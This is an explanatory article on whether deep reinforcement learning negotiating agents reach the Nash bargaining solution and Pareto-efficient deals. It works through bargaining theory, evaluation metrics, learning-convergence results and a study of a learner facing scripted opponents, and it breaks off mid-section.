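# Can deep reinforcement learning agents learn to bargain toward the Nash bargaining solution and Pareto-efficient deals?

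## What are the Nash bargaining solution and Pareto efficiency?

In bargaining, parties who could gain from working together settle how to share the gain, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a car or a union negotiates with an employer. Economists have modelled bargaining mathematically since the nineteenth century, and computer scientists have worked on software that negotiates since the 1980s. Many recent bargaining agents learn by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays thousands of practice negotiations and is adjusted to make choices followed by high scores more likely.

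Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize its own payoff, which doesn't guarantee that its deals will be efficient or fair. A deal is inefficient if another deal would have left both parties better off. Fairness concerns how the parties divide the available value. A deal can meet either standard without meeting the other. The usual test of efficiency is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and a common formal standard of fairness comes from the mathematician John Nash.

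### Bargaining problems and efficient deals

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, defined a bargaining problem by the set of payoff pairs (u1, u2) that two parties can reach by agreeing and the disagreement point (d1, d2), the payoffs they receive if they make no deal. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that express how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another. Nash assumed that the parties can toss a coin to choose between any two deals, which makes the set of payoff pairs convex (it has no dents). He also assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, which learning agents rarely do.

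*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) trains agents on a small game that illustrates these definitions. Two agents divide three issues, each of which can be split in any proportion. The whole of issue 1 is worth 1 point to the first agent, issue 2 is worth 2 and issue 3 is worth 3. To the second agent, they are worth 3, 2 and 1. If the agents fail to agree, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

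Splitting every issue down the middle gives each agent half of 6 points, or (3, 3). This is wasteful, even though it looks fair, because both agents could gain from a trade. If the first agent gives up its half of issue 1 in return for the other half of issue 3, it loses 0.5 and gains 1.5, while the second agent gains 1.5 and loses 0.5. Both end up at 4.

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would raise one party's payoff without lowering the other's. The payoff pairs of all Pareto-efficient deals form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of three straight segments. It starts at (0, 6), where the second agent holds everything. Issues then move to the first agent in order of how little the second agent loses per point the first gains. Issue 3 moves first, because the second agent loses 1 point for every 3 the first gains, and the frontier runs to (3, 5). Issue 2 moves next, with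 the second agent losing 1 point for each point the first gains, which takes the frontier to (5, 3). Issue 1 moves last, with the second agent losing 3 points for each point the first gains, and the frontier ends at (6, 0).

Efficiency alone therefore does little to narrow the choice of deal. The deal at (6, 0), in which the first agent takes everything, is as efficient as any other on the frontier.

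### Nash's solution

Nash's proposal picks one point from the frontier. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point:

max (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), over deals that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff.

This quantity is the Nash product, and the deal that maximises it is the Nash bargaining solution. In the three-issue game, an even split gives 3 × 3 = 9. If the first agent takes all of issues 2 and 3, the payoffs are (5, 3) and the product is 15. Along the middle piece of the frontier, the payoffs sum to 8, so the product is u1(8 − u1), which peaks at u1 = 4. On the outer pieces, the product never exceeds 15. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore (4, 4), with a product of 16. The first agent gets issue 3, the second gets issue 1, and they split issue 2 equally.

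A product may seem an arbitrary thing to maximise. Nash did not assume it, however. He derived it from four requirements, or axioms, that he thought any reasonable solution should satisfy:

- Efficiency: the solution is a Pareto-efficient deal. This rules out the even split at (3, 3).
- Symmetry: if the bargaining problem looks the same with the parties swapped, they gain equally. This rules out (5, 3) in the three-issue game, along with any rule that favours a party for its name. Nash read the axiom as equality of bargaining skill.
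- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the chosen deal. This rules out any comparison of one party's points with the other's. Nash built the requirement into his notion of utility and did not list it separately.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain deal, and some of the deals they passed over become unavailable, they still choose it. This rules out solutions that depend on prizes nobody was going to receive.

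In the three-issue game, efficiency and symmetry alone determine the solution because the set of payoff pairs is symmetric. For asymmetric problems, Nash's proof also uses the other two axioms. It starts by setting the disagreement point at (0, 0) and rescaling each party's utilities so that the deal with the highest product is at (1, 1). No reachable pair can then sum to more than 2, since otherwise some lottery between that pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where payoffs sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require choosing (1, 1). The actual set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is still the choice.

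*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that an axiom of individual rationality can replace the efficiency axiom. This weaker axiom requires only that both parties do better than they would without a deal, but combined with the other three axioms, it still yields the efficient deal.

Nash's example shows why the disagreement point and the choice of scale matter. Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, worth 12 to him in total. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, worth 6 to him in total. Without a trade, they keep their goods, so the disagreement point is (12, 6). The trade with the highest Nash product has Bill give up everything but the box and Jack give up everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill's points and Jack's points are not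 in a common unit, so these gains don't show that Bill got the better of the trade.

Changing the disagreement point moves the solution even when the possible deals stay the same. If the first agent in the three-issue game has an outside offer worth 2 points, the product becomes (u1 − 2)u2, which is largest at (5, 3), a deal that was lopsided without the outside offer. Judging whether a learned deal is fair therefore requires knowing what each agent would have received without it.

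The Nash bargaining solution is a deal, whereas a Nash equilibrium, a separate idea from the same mathematician, is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. Suppose the first agent always demands issues 2 and 3 and refuses anything less, while the second agent accepts any offer worth at least 3 points and rejects the rest. Neither can improve its payoff by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and its outcome is (5, 3). It is also an equilibrium for both agents to reject every offer forever, which leaves them with nothing. An equilibrium can therefore be inefficient, unfair, or both. Nash tried to connect the two ideas in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), where he derived a solution once from axioms and once from a model of the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone.

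### Rival solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which says roughly that a party should not lose out when better deals become possible. They proved that the resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution. Their rule finds the most each party could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff, then selects the efficient deal that gives each party the same fraction of its own maximum gain.

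The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two parties' gains, and the utilitarian solution maximises their sum. Both depend on comparing one party's points with the other's, so neither is scale invariant. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant, as Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) note in a comparison of the four rules in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Garrido-Merchán (2026) lists it as not scale invariant in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, but this is a slip, because dividing each party's gain by its own maximum cancels the units.

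In the three-issue game, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give (4, 4), the same deal as the Nash solution. The utilitarian rule is indifferent among all the deals from (3, 5) to (5, 3), including (4, 4), because each sums to 8. An agent that learns to reach (4, 4) could therefore be following any of the four rules.

Doubling all of the first agent's values, to 2, 4 and 6, breaks the symmetry. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky deals stay the same, while the other two move in opposite directions. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky separate only if the agents' utilities differ in a way that no rescaling can remove. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two parties divide a single pie. The first values every slice equally, while the second is averse to risk and has a utility equal to the square root of its share.

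| Solution | What it does | Three-issue game | First agent's values doubled | First party's share of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | (4, 4) | Same deal as before | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives equal fractions of the maximum gains | (4, 4) | Same deal as before | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | Maximises the smaller gain | (4, 4) | First agent gets only six sevenths of issue 3 | 0.618 |
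| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum of gains | Anything from (3, 5) to (5, 3) | First agent gets all of issues 2 and 3 | 0.750 |

The choice among these rules has practical consequences, because agents that follow different ones can fail to agree at all.

### How researchers score learned deals

The simplest score is the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. It doesn't measure the quality of those agreements, and it is no longer informative for strong agents. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in simulated price negotiations. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much they gained.

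When a buyer and seller negotiate only over price, every price between their limits is Pareto-efficient, provided that utility is linear in money and delay doesn't reduce either side's gains. Suppose the seller will take no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100. At a price of 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller 10; at 80, each gains 20. Changing the price only transfers part of the surplus of 40 from one to the other, so the only inefficient outcome is failing to reach a deal. Efficiency doesn't settle which price is fair. The Nash bargaining solution here is the midpoint, 80, where both make the same profit.

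A natural score for such games is the agent's share of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues split it into two factors: how often the agent agrees when a deal is possible, and what fraction of the surplus it gets when it does. An agent that closes 80% of the possible deals and takes 60% of the surplus in each ends up with 48% overall. The first factor shows how much surplus is lost to both sides through missed deals, and the second shows how the rest is divided. They score episodes with no mutually acceptable price separately, because the agent should walk away from those. *PieArena* (2026), another negotiation test for language models, makes the same distinction between total pie and pie share.

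When a negotiation covers several issues, the parties can agree on a Pareto-inefficient deal, so researchers need to measure how far deals fall short. Some count the percentage of deals that are exactly Pareto-efficient, which treats a deal just short of the Pareto frontier the same as one far from it. Others measure the straight-line distance from the deal's payoffs to the frontier. For fairness, they often use either the Nash product or the distance to the Nash bargaining solution, which *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) calls the Nash distance. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) divides the average Nash product achieved by the average of the best possible products and calls the result Nash efficiency.

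Applied to the three-issue game, these scores can rank the same deals differently.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Distance to the frontier | Distance to the Nash solution | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining solution | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| First agent takes issues 2 and 3 | (5, 3) | 0 | 1.41 | 15 |
| Even split of every issue | (3, 3) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 9 |
| First agent takes everything | (6, 0) | 0 | 4.47 | 0 |
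| No deal | (0, 0) | 5.66 | 5.66 | 0 |

The even split, which is equal but wasteful, is as far from the Nash solution as the (5, 3) deal, which is efficient but unequal. The two deals have different Nash products, but the product combines efficiency and fairness, so a low value could mean that a deal was wasteful or that it was one-sided. Reporting the distance to the frontier alongside a fairness score avoids this ambiguity. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) report both for a ten-term car purchase, along with the deal rate and each side's payoff. They first rescale payoffs so that 0 is the party's walk-away value and 1 is its ideal outcome. Without such rescaling, distances would depend on the units used for each party's utility.

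The Nash product can be summarized over many deals by averaging the products of individual deals or by multiplying the agents' average payoffs. If two agents take turns grabbing everything, so that half of their deals are (6, 0) and half are (0, 6), every deal has a Nash product of 0, and so the average product is 0. But each agent's average payoff is 3, so the product of the averages is 9, even though every deal is one-sided. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* averages the products of individual deals, while Li and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, multiply average payoffs, so their figures are not comparable.

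### Learning to bargain

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has seen, such as its own values, the offers so far and the time left, to its next offer, acceptance or rejection. One complete negotiation is an episode. The agent receives a reward, a number that the designer defines, typically its own payoff from the deal, with zero or a penalty if the talks fail. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable weights θ. One basic method, REINFORCE, changes the weights after each action as follows:

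θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, G is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The gradient term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, so actions that precede large rewards become more frequent. The formula includes the other party's payoff only if the designer makes it part of G. If a selfish learner reaches a fair deal, the cause must therefore be the opponents it met or the rules of the game.

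Those opponents come in two main kinds. A scripted opponent follows a fixed bargaining rule, such as demanding a lot at first and conceding as the deadline nears. In self-play, the learner bargains with itself, copies of itself, or agents learning alongside it. The kind of opponent affects both the outcome and the mathematics of the learning problem. As Garrido-Merchán explains, a learner facing opponents that don't change has an ordinary single-agent problem with a stable best answer. When the opponents learn too, the best answer shifts during training. Designers can also draw a new opponent for each episode from a larger collection. The opponent mix is the set of opponents the learner meets and how often it meets each one.

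Much of the research uses a game called Deal or No Deal, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* as a task for agents that negotiate in written English. Two players divide a pool of 5 to 7 items of three types: books, hats and balls (basketballs in some later versions). Each player has private values for the three types, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every type is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. Items cannot be divided. Li and colleagues use a version without conversation, in which the players take turns proposing splits for up to 10 turns, five each. If they reach no agreement by then, both score zero. Li and colleagues estimate that the player who moves first could face about 13 trillion situations that differ in what that player knows.

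People do not play the game perfectly either. Of the 5,808 conversations that Lewis and colleagues collected from paid volunteers online, 80.1% ended in a deal. Of those deals, 76.9% were Pareto-efficient, so only about 62% of all conversations produced an efficient deal.

In Deal or No Deal, unlike the three-issue game, the fairness rules can select different deals. Take a pool of one book, two hats and three balls. The first player values a book at 4, a hat at 0 and a ball at 2; the second values them at 1, 3 and 1. If the first player takes one item of each type and the second takes the rest, the scores are (6, 5), and a hat is wasted on the first player. If the first player takes the book and all the balls, the scores are (10, 6), which has both the highest Nash product, 60, and the highest sum. If the first player leaves one ball behind, the scores are (8, 7), with a product of only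 56. The egalitarian rule selects (8, 7), which is also the deal that comes closest to giving the players equal fractions of their maximum gains without randomizing between deals.

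## Does theory predict that self-interested learners reach the Nash solution?

Game theorists have found bargaining rules under which self-interested players reach the Nash bargaining solution, or come close to it. Changing the rules can change the result, and learning algorithms do not always find the strategies that lead to the Nash solution.

### Alternating offers

The best-known rules come from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split, which player 2 accepts or rejects. After a rejection, player 2 makes the next proposal, and they alternate with no limit on the number of rounds. In the most familiar version, each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal to player i by a discount factor δi, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A player with a discount factor of 0.95 loses 5% of a deal's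 value per round.

As in the three-issue game, Nash equilibrium alone does not determine the split, because empty threats can support any division. If player 1 insists on 0.8 and player 2 offers 0.79, for example, player 1 would lose by rejecting the offer, because a share of 0.8 a round later is worth only 0.76 now. Rubinstein therefore used a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy must be a best reply from every point in the negotiation, including points the players never reach.

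Let a be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and b the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. By rejecting, player 2 can get b one round later, which is worth δ2b now, so player 1 offers exactly that much. Player 2 reasons the same way when it proposes:

1 − a = δ2b and 1 − b = δ1a

Substituting b = 1 − δ1a into the first equation gives the first proposer's share:

a = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

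Player 2 accepts at once, so the players lose nothing to delay. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, present a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no other subgame-perfect outcome exists. Let m be the least that player 1 can get as proposer in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and M the most that player 2 can get as proposer. Player 2 accepts any offer worth more than δ2M, so m is at least 1 − δ2M. Player 1 can get at least δ1m by rejecting player 2's offer, so M is at most 1 − δ1m. Together, these bounds imply that m is at least (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). The same argument with "least" and "most" swapped shows that player 1 can't get more than this.

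If both discount factors are 0.95, player 1 gets 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.513. If player 2's is 0.90 instead, player 1 gets 0.10/0.145, or about 0.690. The more patient player would still get 0.655 if it moved second, so in this example patience matters much more than going first.

### How the split approaches the Nash solution

With equal patience, the first proposer's share simplifies to 1/(1 + δ), which falls towards one half as δ approaches 1. The connection to the Nash product also holds when the parties bargain over several issues. Suppose player 1's proposal gives payoffs (u1, u2) and player 2's gives (v1, v2). Each proposer leaves the other just willing to accept, so v1 = δu1 and u2 = δv2. The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product, because u1u2 = δu1v2 = v1v2. Since the product has a single peak along the Pareto frontier, the proposals lie on either side of it. As δ approaches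 1, both converge to the peak.

In the three-issue game, with δ at 0.95 and every proposal covering all three issues, the first agent would propose payoffs of about (4.10, 3.90) and the second (3.90, 4.10). Both proposals move toward the Nash solution of (4, 4) as δ approaches 1 and delay reduces payoffs less.

If the players are not equally patient, their agreement approaches a weighted Nash solution as the time between offers, τ, shrinks to zero. This solution maximises u1^(1/ρ1) × u2^(1/ρ2), where ρi is player i's rate of impatience and δi = e^(−ρiτ) is the player's discount factor, so it gives the more patient player more weight. Player 1's share of the pie approaches ρ2/(ρ1 + ρ2), which is 0.673 for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90 per original round. Cutting each round to a tenth of its length already lowers player 1's share from 0.690 to 0.674. The weighted solution is efficient,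 but the ordinary Nash solution would split the pie equally.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that a risk of breakdown can replace impatience. Suppose the players don't mind waiting, but each rejection carries a probability p that the talks collapse. The same argument works with 1 − p in place of δ and with gains measured from what each player receives after a collapse. As p approaches zero, the outcome approaches the unweighted Nash solution.

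The limit also depends on how the game treats outside offers. If the first agent in the three-issue game receives 2 points whenever talks break down, the limit is (5, 3), the Nash solution for a disagreement point of (2, 0). If the agent may instead choose to leave for 2 points after rejecting an offer, the limit stays at (4, 4), because leaving would earn it less than continuing to bargain and its threat to leave is therefore not credible. An experimenter who scores both environments against the same disagreement point will misjudge one of them.

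### Rules that break the link

In the ultimatum game, one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Rejecting it leaves the responder with nothing, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer takes everything, or all but the smallest unit if the responder accepts only when it gains something. Adding rounds does not help the responder if the same player makes every offer. The textbook chapter *Bargaining Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) notes that the proposer then gets its best possible deal however patient the responder is.

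A deadline has a similar effect. With one round left, the proposer's share is 1. With n rounds left, the proposer must match what the responder would get by waiting, so its share is 1 minus δ times the proposer's share with n − 1 rounds left. With δ at 0.95 and ten rounds, player 2 makes the last offer and player 1 gets only 0.206. An eleventh round would give player 1 the last offer and raise its share to 0.805. With 100 rounds, the deadline matters less and player 1 gets 0.510. Without discounting, though, whoever makes the last offer takes everything, no matter how many rounds there are. The ten-turn limit in Li and colleagues' version of Deal or No Deal creates the same kind of pressure, although private values and indivisible items complicate the calculation.

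Charging the players a fixed cost per round, instead of a percentage, also produces extreme results. Rubinstein found that if player 1's cost is even slightly lower than player 2's, player 1 gets the whole pie. If player 1's cost is higher, player 1 gets only an amount equal to player 2's cost. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, some with delayed agreement. A small penalty per turn in a reinforcement learning environment may therefore cause a large change in the predicted split.

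Under other bargaining rules, theory does not predict a single outcome. In Nash's demand game, both players name their demands at the same time and receive them only if the two are compatible. If one player demands 0.7 of the total, the other's best response is to demand 0.3, so every efficient split is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand everything and get nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein note that every efficient split is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium even if the players can repeat their simultaneous proposals.

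Nash's own remedy was to make the players slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible, so that a larger demand carries a greater chance of getting nothing. When two players divide a pie, asking for slightly more raises this risk equally for both. The player demanding less has less to lose and therefore more reason to ask for more, so the players are in equilibrium only when their demands are equal. For a general set of deals, Nash showed that equilibria with some chance of agreement approach the Nash solution as the uncertainty shrinks.

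Even Rubinstein's result can fail when offers must be made in coarse units. If the players divide a dollar in whole cents and their common discount factor exceeds 0.99, any split can be a subgame-perfect outcome. A round's delay then costs less than a cent, so a player can credibly refuse an offer one cent below what it expects to get in the next round. Many simulated negotiations use far coarser units than cents. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) found that multiple equilibria can also arise if a separate game determines the players' payoffs while they disagree.

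### Private values can rule out full efficiency

In all these games, the players know what each deal is worth to the other. When they don't, even efficiency may be out of reach. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with a single object and one potential buyer. Their impossibility theorem assumes that:

- The seller's cost and the buyer's value are private and statistically independent.
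- Each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Utility is linear in money.
- Both parties take part voluntarily, and no outsider subsidises the trade.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The obstacle is bluffing. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 4 and the buyer's value is 1 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a seller with a cost of 4 sells half the time and must receive at least 4 per sale on average. A seller with a cost of 0 could pretend its cost was 4 and earn at least 2 per negotiation on average, so an efficient procedure must let it earn that much without bluffing. Similarly, a buyer with a value of 5 must gain at least 2. The low-cost seller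 and the high-value buyer each appear half the time, so the two sides together need an average of at least 2 per negotiation. But the possible trades create surpluses of 5, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 1.75, which is too little for every worthwhile trade to take place without outside money.

Full efficiency is possible in this two-value case if the costs are 0 or 2 and the values 1 or 3, because the traders then gain less by bluffing. The theorem covers continuous ranges, where there are no such exceptions. When cost and value are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the buyer and seller trade under the best achievable rule only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 0.25. They obtain 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible surplus and complete only 56% of the worthwhile trades.

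A simple procedure can reach that ceiling. The buyer and seller submit sealed bids and trade at the average if the buyer's bid is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b bids 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.5 then asks for 0.583 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 bids 0.55, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. Better training would not recover this loss, because each is already responding optimally to the other's strategy.

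More generally, if two agents exceed the ceiling, at least one could earn more by bluffing or by refusing to take part. Further training on its own payoff would tend to teach it to do so. A training method can avoid this limit only by changing the problem, for example by making honesty part of the reward.

McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that utility is linear in money and found that efficient trade can then be possible. In a later version, they identify strong risk aversion as one condition that can make it possible. This exception does not apply to agents whose reward is simply their profit. The theorem also does not directly cover Deal or No Deal,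 which has no money and uses discrete values, although its players also have reasons to hide what they want.

Private information also brings back multiple equilibria. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a version of Rubinstein's game in which player 1 doesn't know player 2's cost of delay. In some equilibria of this game, both players hold out for many rounds because each expects the other to see an early concession as weakness.

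### Which equilibria learning algorithms reach

Players who learn may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, studied this problem in an ultimatum game between a firm and a worker. The firm offers a share of the surplus, and the worker simultaneously sets the lowest share they will accept. The game is at a Nash equilibrium whenever the offer equals that minimum.

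Both players learn by Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, an algorithm that tracks what each action would have earned against the opponent's past play. It repeatedly chooses the mixture of actions x that maximises

η⟨U, x⟩ − ½‖x − α‖²

Here U lists the accumulated payoffs, η is the learning rate, and the second term keeps x close to a reference point α. With a suitable learning rate, the algorithm is "no-regret", meaning that its average payoff eventually matches or beats that of the best single action in hindsight, whatever the opponent does.

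Kamp and colleagues proved that two such learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium and stay there. The proof assumes that α is zero, that offers and thresholds lie on a grid of D + 1 evenly spaced shares, with D > 2, and that each player learns what every action would have earned. The result holds for any starting strategies and any positive learning rate. It applies to the players' final strategies, whereas many results in this field cover only their average over training.

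The argument follows the highest threshold the worker still uses. Suppose the players divide the surplus in tenths and this threshold is 0.5. If the firm offers 0.5, the worker always accepts and the firm keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when the worker accepts and nothing otherwise. Offering 0.5 therefore earns the firm more on average as long as the worker would refuse 0.4 more than one time in six. But low offers from the firm teach the worker to refuse less often. Either the firm settles on 0.5 first, or the worker's refusals become too rare and the firm moves to lower offers. The highest threshold then falls and can never rise again. Since the grid has finitely many steps, the process must end at an offer the worker always accepts.

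The result is efficient, but the process does not specifically favour an equal split. Across experiments with different grids, learning rates, reference points and starting strategies, the worker's final share ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. With a 30-step grid, a learning rate of 0.5 and reference points of zero, it ranged from 0.133 to 0.333. When the firm's reference point was an offer of 1/6 and the worker's was a threshold of 1/2, most starting strategies led to an equal split. The worker got more than half in most runs only when the firm's reference point favoured the worker.

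The proof's upper bound on training time is a tower of exponentials that grows with the grid, but 8,000 steps were enough in every one-round experiment. The proof also requires much richer feedback than a deep reinforcement learning agent gets, since the agent usually sees only the payoff from the action it took. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for neural-network agents.

Kamp and colleagues also ran a two-round game in which the worker could reject the firm's offer and make a counter-offer. The learners again reached approximate Nash equilibria, but some of these relied on empty threats. The firm sometimes planned to reject a small positive counter-offer, even though that would leave it with nothing. If the worker accepts the opening offer, play never reaches that point, so the mistake never lowers the firm's payoff. Rubinstein's prediction of a unique split depends on ruling out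 such threats, so it may not apply to learners. Garrido-Merchán argues that no amount of training removes the first proposer's advantage, but this assumes that training leads to the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

*Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024), an earlier study of wage bargaining, found that outcomes depended even more on starting strategies. It used a variant of the algorithm that always selects a single action. In the one-round game, with a high enough learning rate, the worker's final share is the lowest of the firm's starting offer, the worker's starting threshold and the worker's reference point. A worker who starts out willing to accept less than half therefore ends up with less than half, even if the firm's starting offer is half.

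With two rounds, the starting threat can almost entirely determine the split. In Kamp and Fish's example, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 initially offers one half to each of two equally skilled candidates. On a grid of twentieths, one candidate starts out willing to accept 0.05, plans to give the firm everything in the second round, and ends up with 0.05. The other initially demands 0.95, plans to offer the firm only about 0.06 in the second round, and ends up with 0.95.

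Ruling out empty threats would not always prevent such inequality. Kamp and Fish also analysed a market in which firms and candidates can leave a negotiation and find new partners. In subgame-perfect equilibrium, identical candidates can receive different wages because everyone expects them to bargain differently. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a rematching parameter of 0.1, one equilibrium gives firms about 94% of the surplus, even though neither side starts with an advantage.

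### Training conditions that favour the Nash split

In theory, agents are most likely to reach the Nash split when both can make offers, a coin toss decides who starts, and both have the same discount factor δ, close to 1. A small, equal risk of breakdown after each rejection can replace discounting and also avoids a predictable last turn. The agents should know each other's values, and the units they divide should be small compared with the value lost by delaying agreement one round. The size of the units therefore limits how patient the agents can be. Raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the first proposer's advantage but requires smaller units, because less value is lost with each delay.

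One-sided offers, a short fixed deadline and unequal losses from delay all favour a lopsided deal. With simultaneous demands and coarse units, the deal depends on how the agents learn, and their starting policies can decide it. Random exploration during training might weaken empty threats by taking agents to points where carrying out the threats would lower their own payoff, but the convergence proofs do not establish this. Testing many starting policies would at least show whether a fair result depends on where training began.

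## What do agents learn against scripted opponents?

Against a scripted opponent, a learner only has to find the best reply to a fixed rule. In an early study of such learners in 2020, Chang put the learner in the first agent's role in the three-issue game. Most of the opponents conceded on a timetable whatever the learner did, while two conceded in response to the learner's concessions.

### Chang's learner

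Chang gave the learner two neural networks but no access to the opponent's values. Both networks take in the opponent's latest offer and the round number. The acceptance network outputs the probabilities of accepting and rejecting. If the learner rejects, the offer network makes a counter-offer. For each issue, it outputs the centre and spread of a probability distribution, from which the learner draws its claim at random. The learner tries many different offers when the spread is wide and repeats what has worked when it is narrow.

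Both networks use a method called actor-critic, in which the actor chooses an action and the critic estimates how much reward it will bring. The update is the REINFORCE formula with the critic's estimate in place of the observed reward.

The talks last at most 20 rounds. If the two sides agree before the deadline, the learner's reward is its own payoff from the deal. If they don't, the reward is −1, which is lower than the zero Chang uses for disagreement when locating the Nash point. The reward does not include the opponent's payoff.

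### Opponents that concede on a timetable

A time-based opponent has a target payoff that falls as the deadline approaches. It accepts any offer that meets the target. With payoffs scaled so that its best possible deal is worth 1, the target in round t is

u(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin)(1 − (t/T)^(1/c))

Here T is the deadline, Pmax and Pmin are the opponent's highest and lowest targets, and c controls how early it concedes. If c is below 1, the opponent concedes little until near the end, which negotiation researchers call a Boulware strategy. If c is 1, its target falls in a straight line. If c is above 1, the opponent makes most of its concessions early and is called a Conceder. With targets running from 1 down to 0, halfway to the deadline a Boulware opponent with c = 0.3 still demands 90% of its best payoff, a linear opponent demands 50%, and a Conceder with c = 3 demands 21%.

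Chang worked out when a learner should settle with such an opponent. Suppose they are dividing a single pie. By round t, the opponent has conceded a share of (t/T)^(1/c), and discounting multiplies the value of that share by δ^t. The learner's payoff from settling in round t is therefore

U(t) = (t/T)^(1/c) δ^t

The logarithm of this payoff is (1/c) ln(t/T) + t ln δ, and its slope is 1/(ct) + ln δ. The first term is the proportional gain from waiting a little longer for a better offer. The second, which is negative, is the proportional loss from delay. They cancel when

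t = −1/(c ln δ)

If this falls after the deadline, the learner should wait as long as it can. The table shows the formula's results for a 20-round negotiation, with the learner's share of the pie in brackets.

| Discount factor δ | Boulware, c = 0.3 | Linear, c = 1 | Conceder, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Round 20 (100%) | Round 19.5 (97%) | Round 6.5 (69%) |
| 0.90 | Round 20 (100%) | Round 9.5 (47%) | Round 3.2 (54%) |
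| 0.85 | Round 20 (100%) | Round 6.2 (31%) | Round 2.1 (47%) |

Chang's reward scheme required a deal before round 20, so the last round for a deal was 19, when the Boulware opponent in the table would concede 84%. The Nash solution for this pie is an equal split in every case. A perfectly trained learner would end up close to that split in some cells of the table and far from it in others, depending on when the opponent concedes and the penalty for delay.

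### Learning when to accept

Chang first trained the acceptance network on its own, with the opponent making the offers. Without discounting, the network learned that later offers were better and waited longer and longer until it hit the deadline and received a reward of −1. After that, it tended to settle somewhat too early. Its timing was worst where the payoff curve was flat. Over 100 games, it missed the best round by an average of 11.6 rounds against a nearly linear opponent (c = 0.95), but by only 1 round against an extreme Conceder (c = 10).

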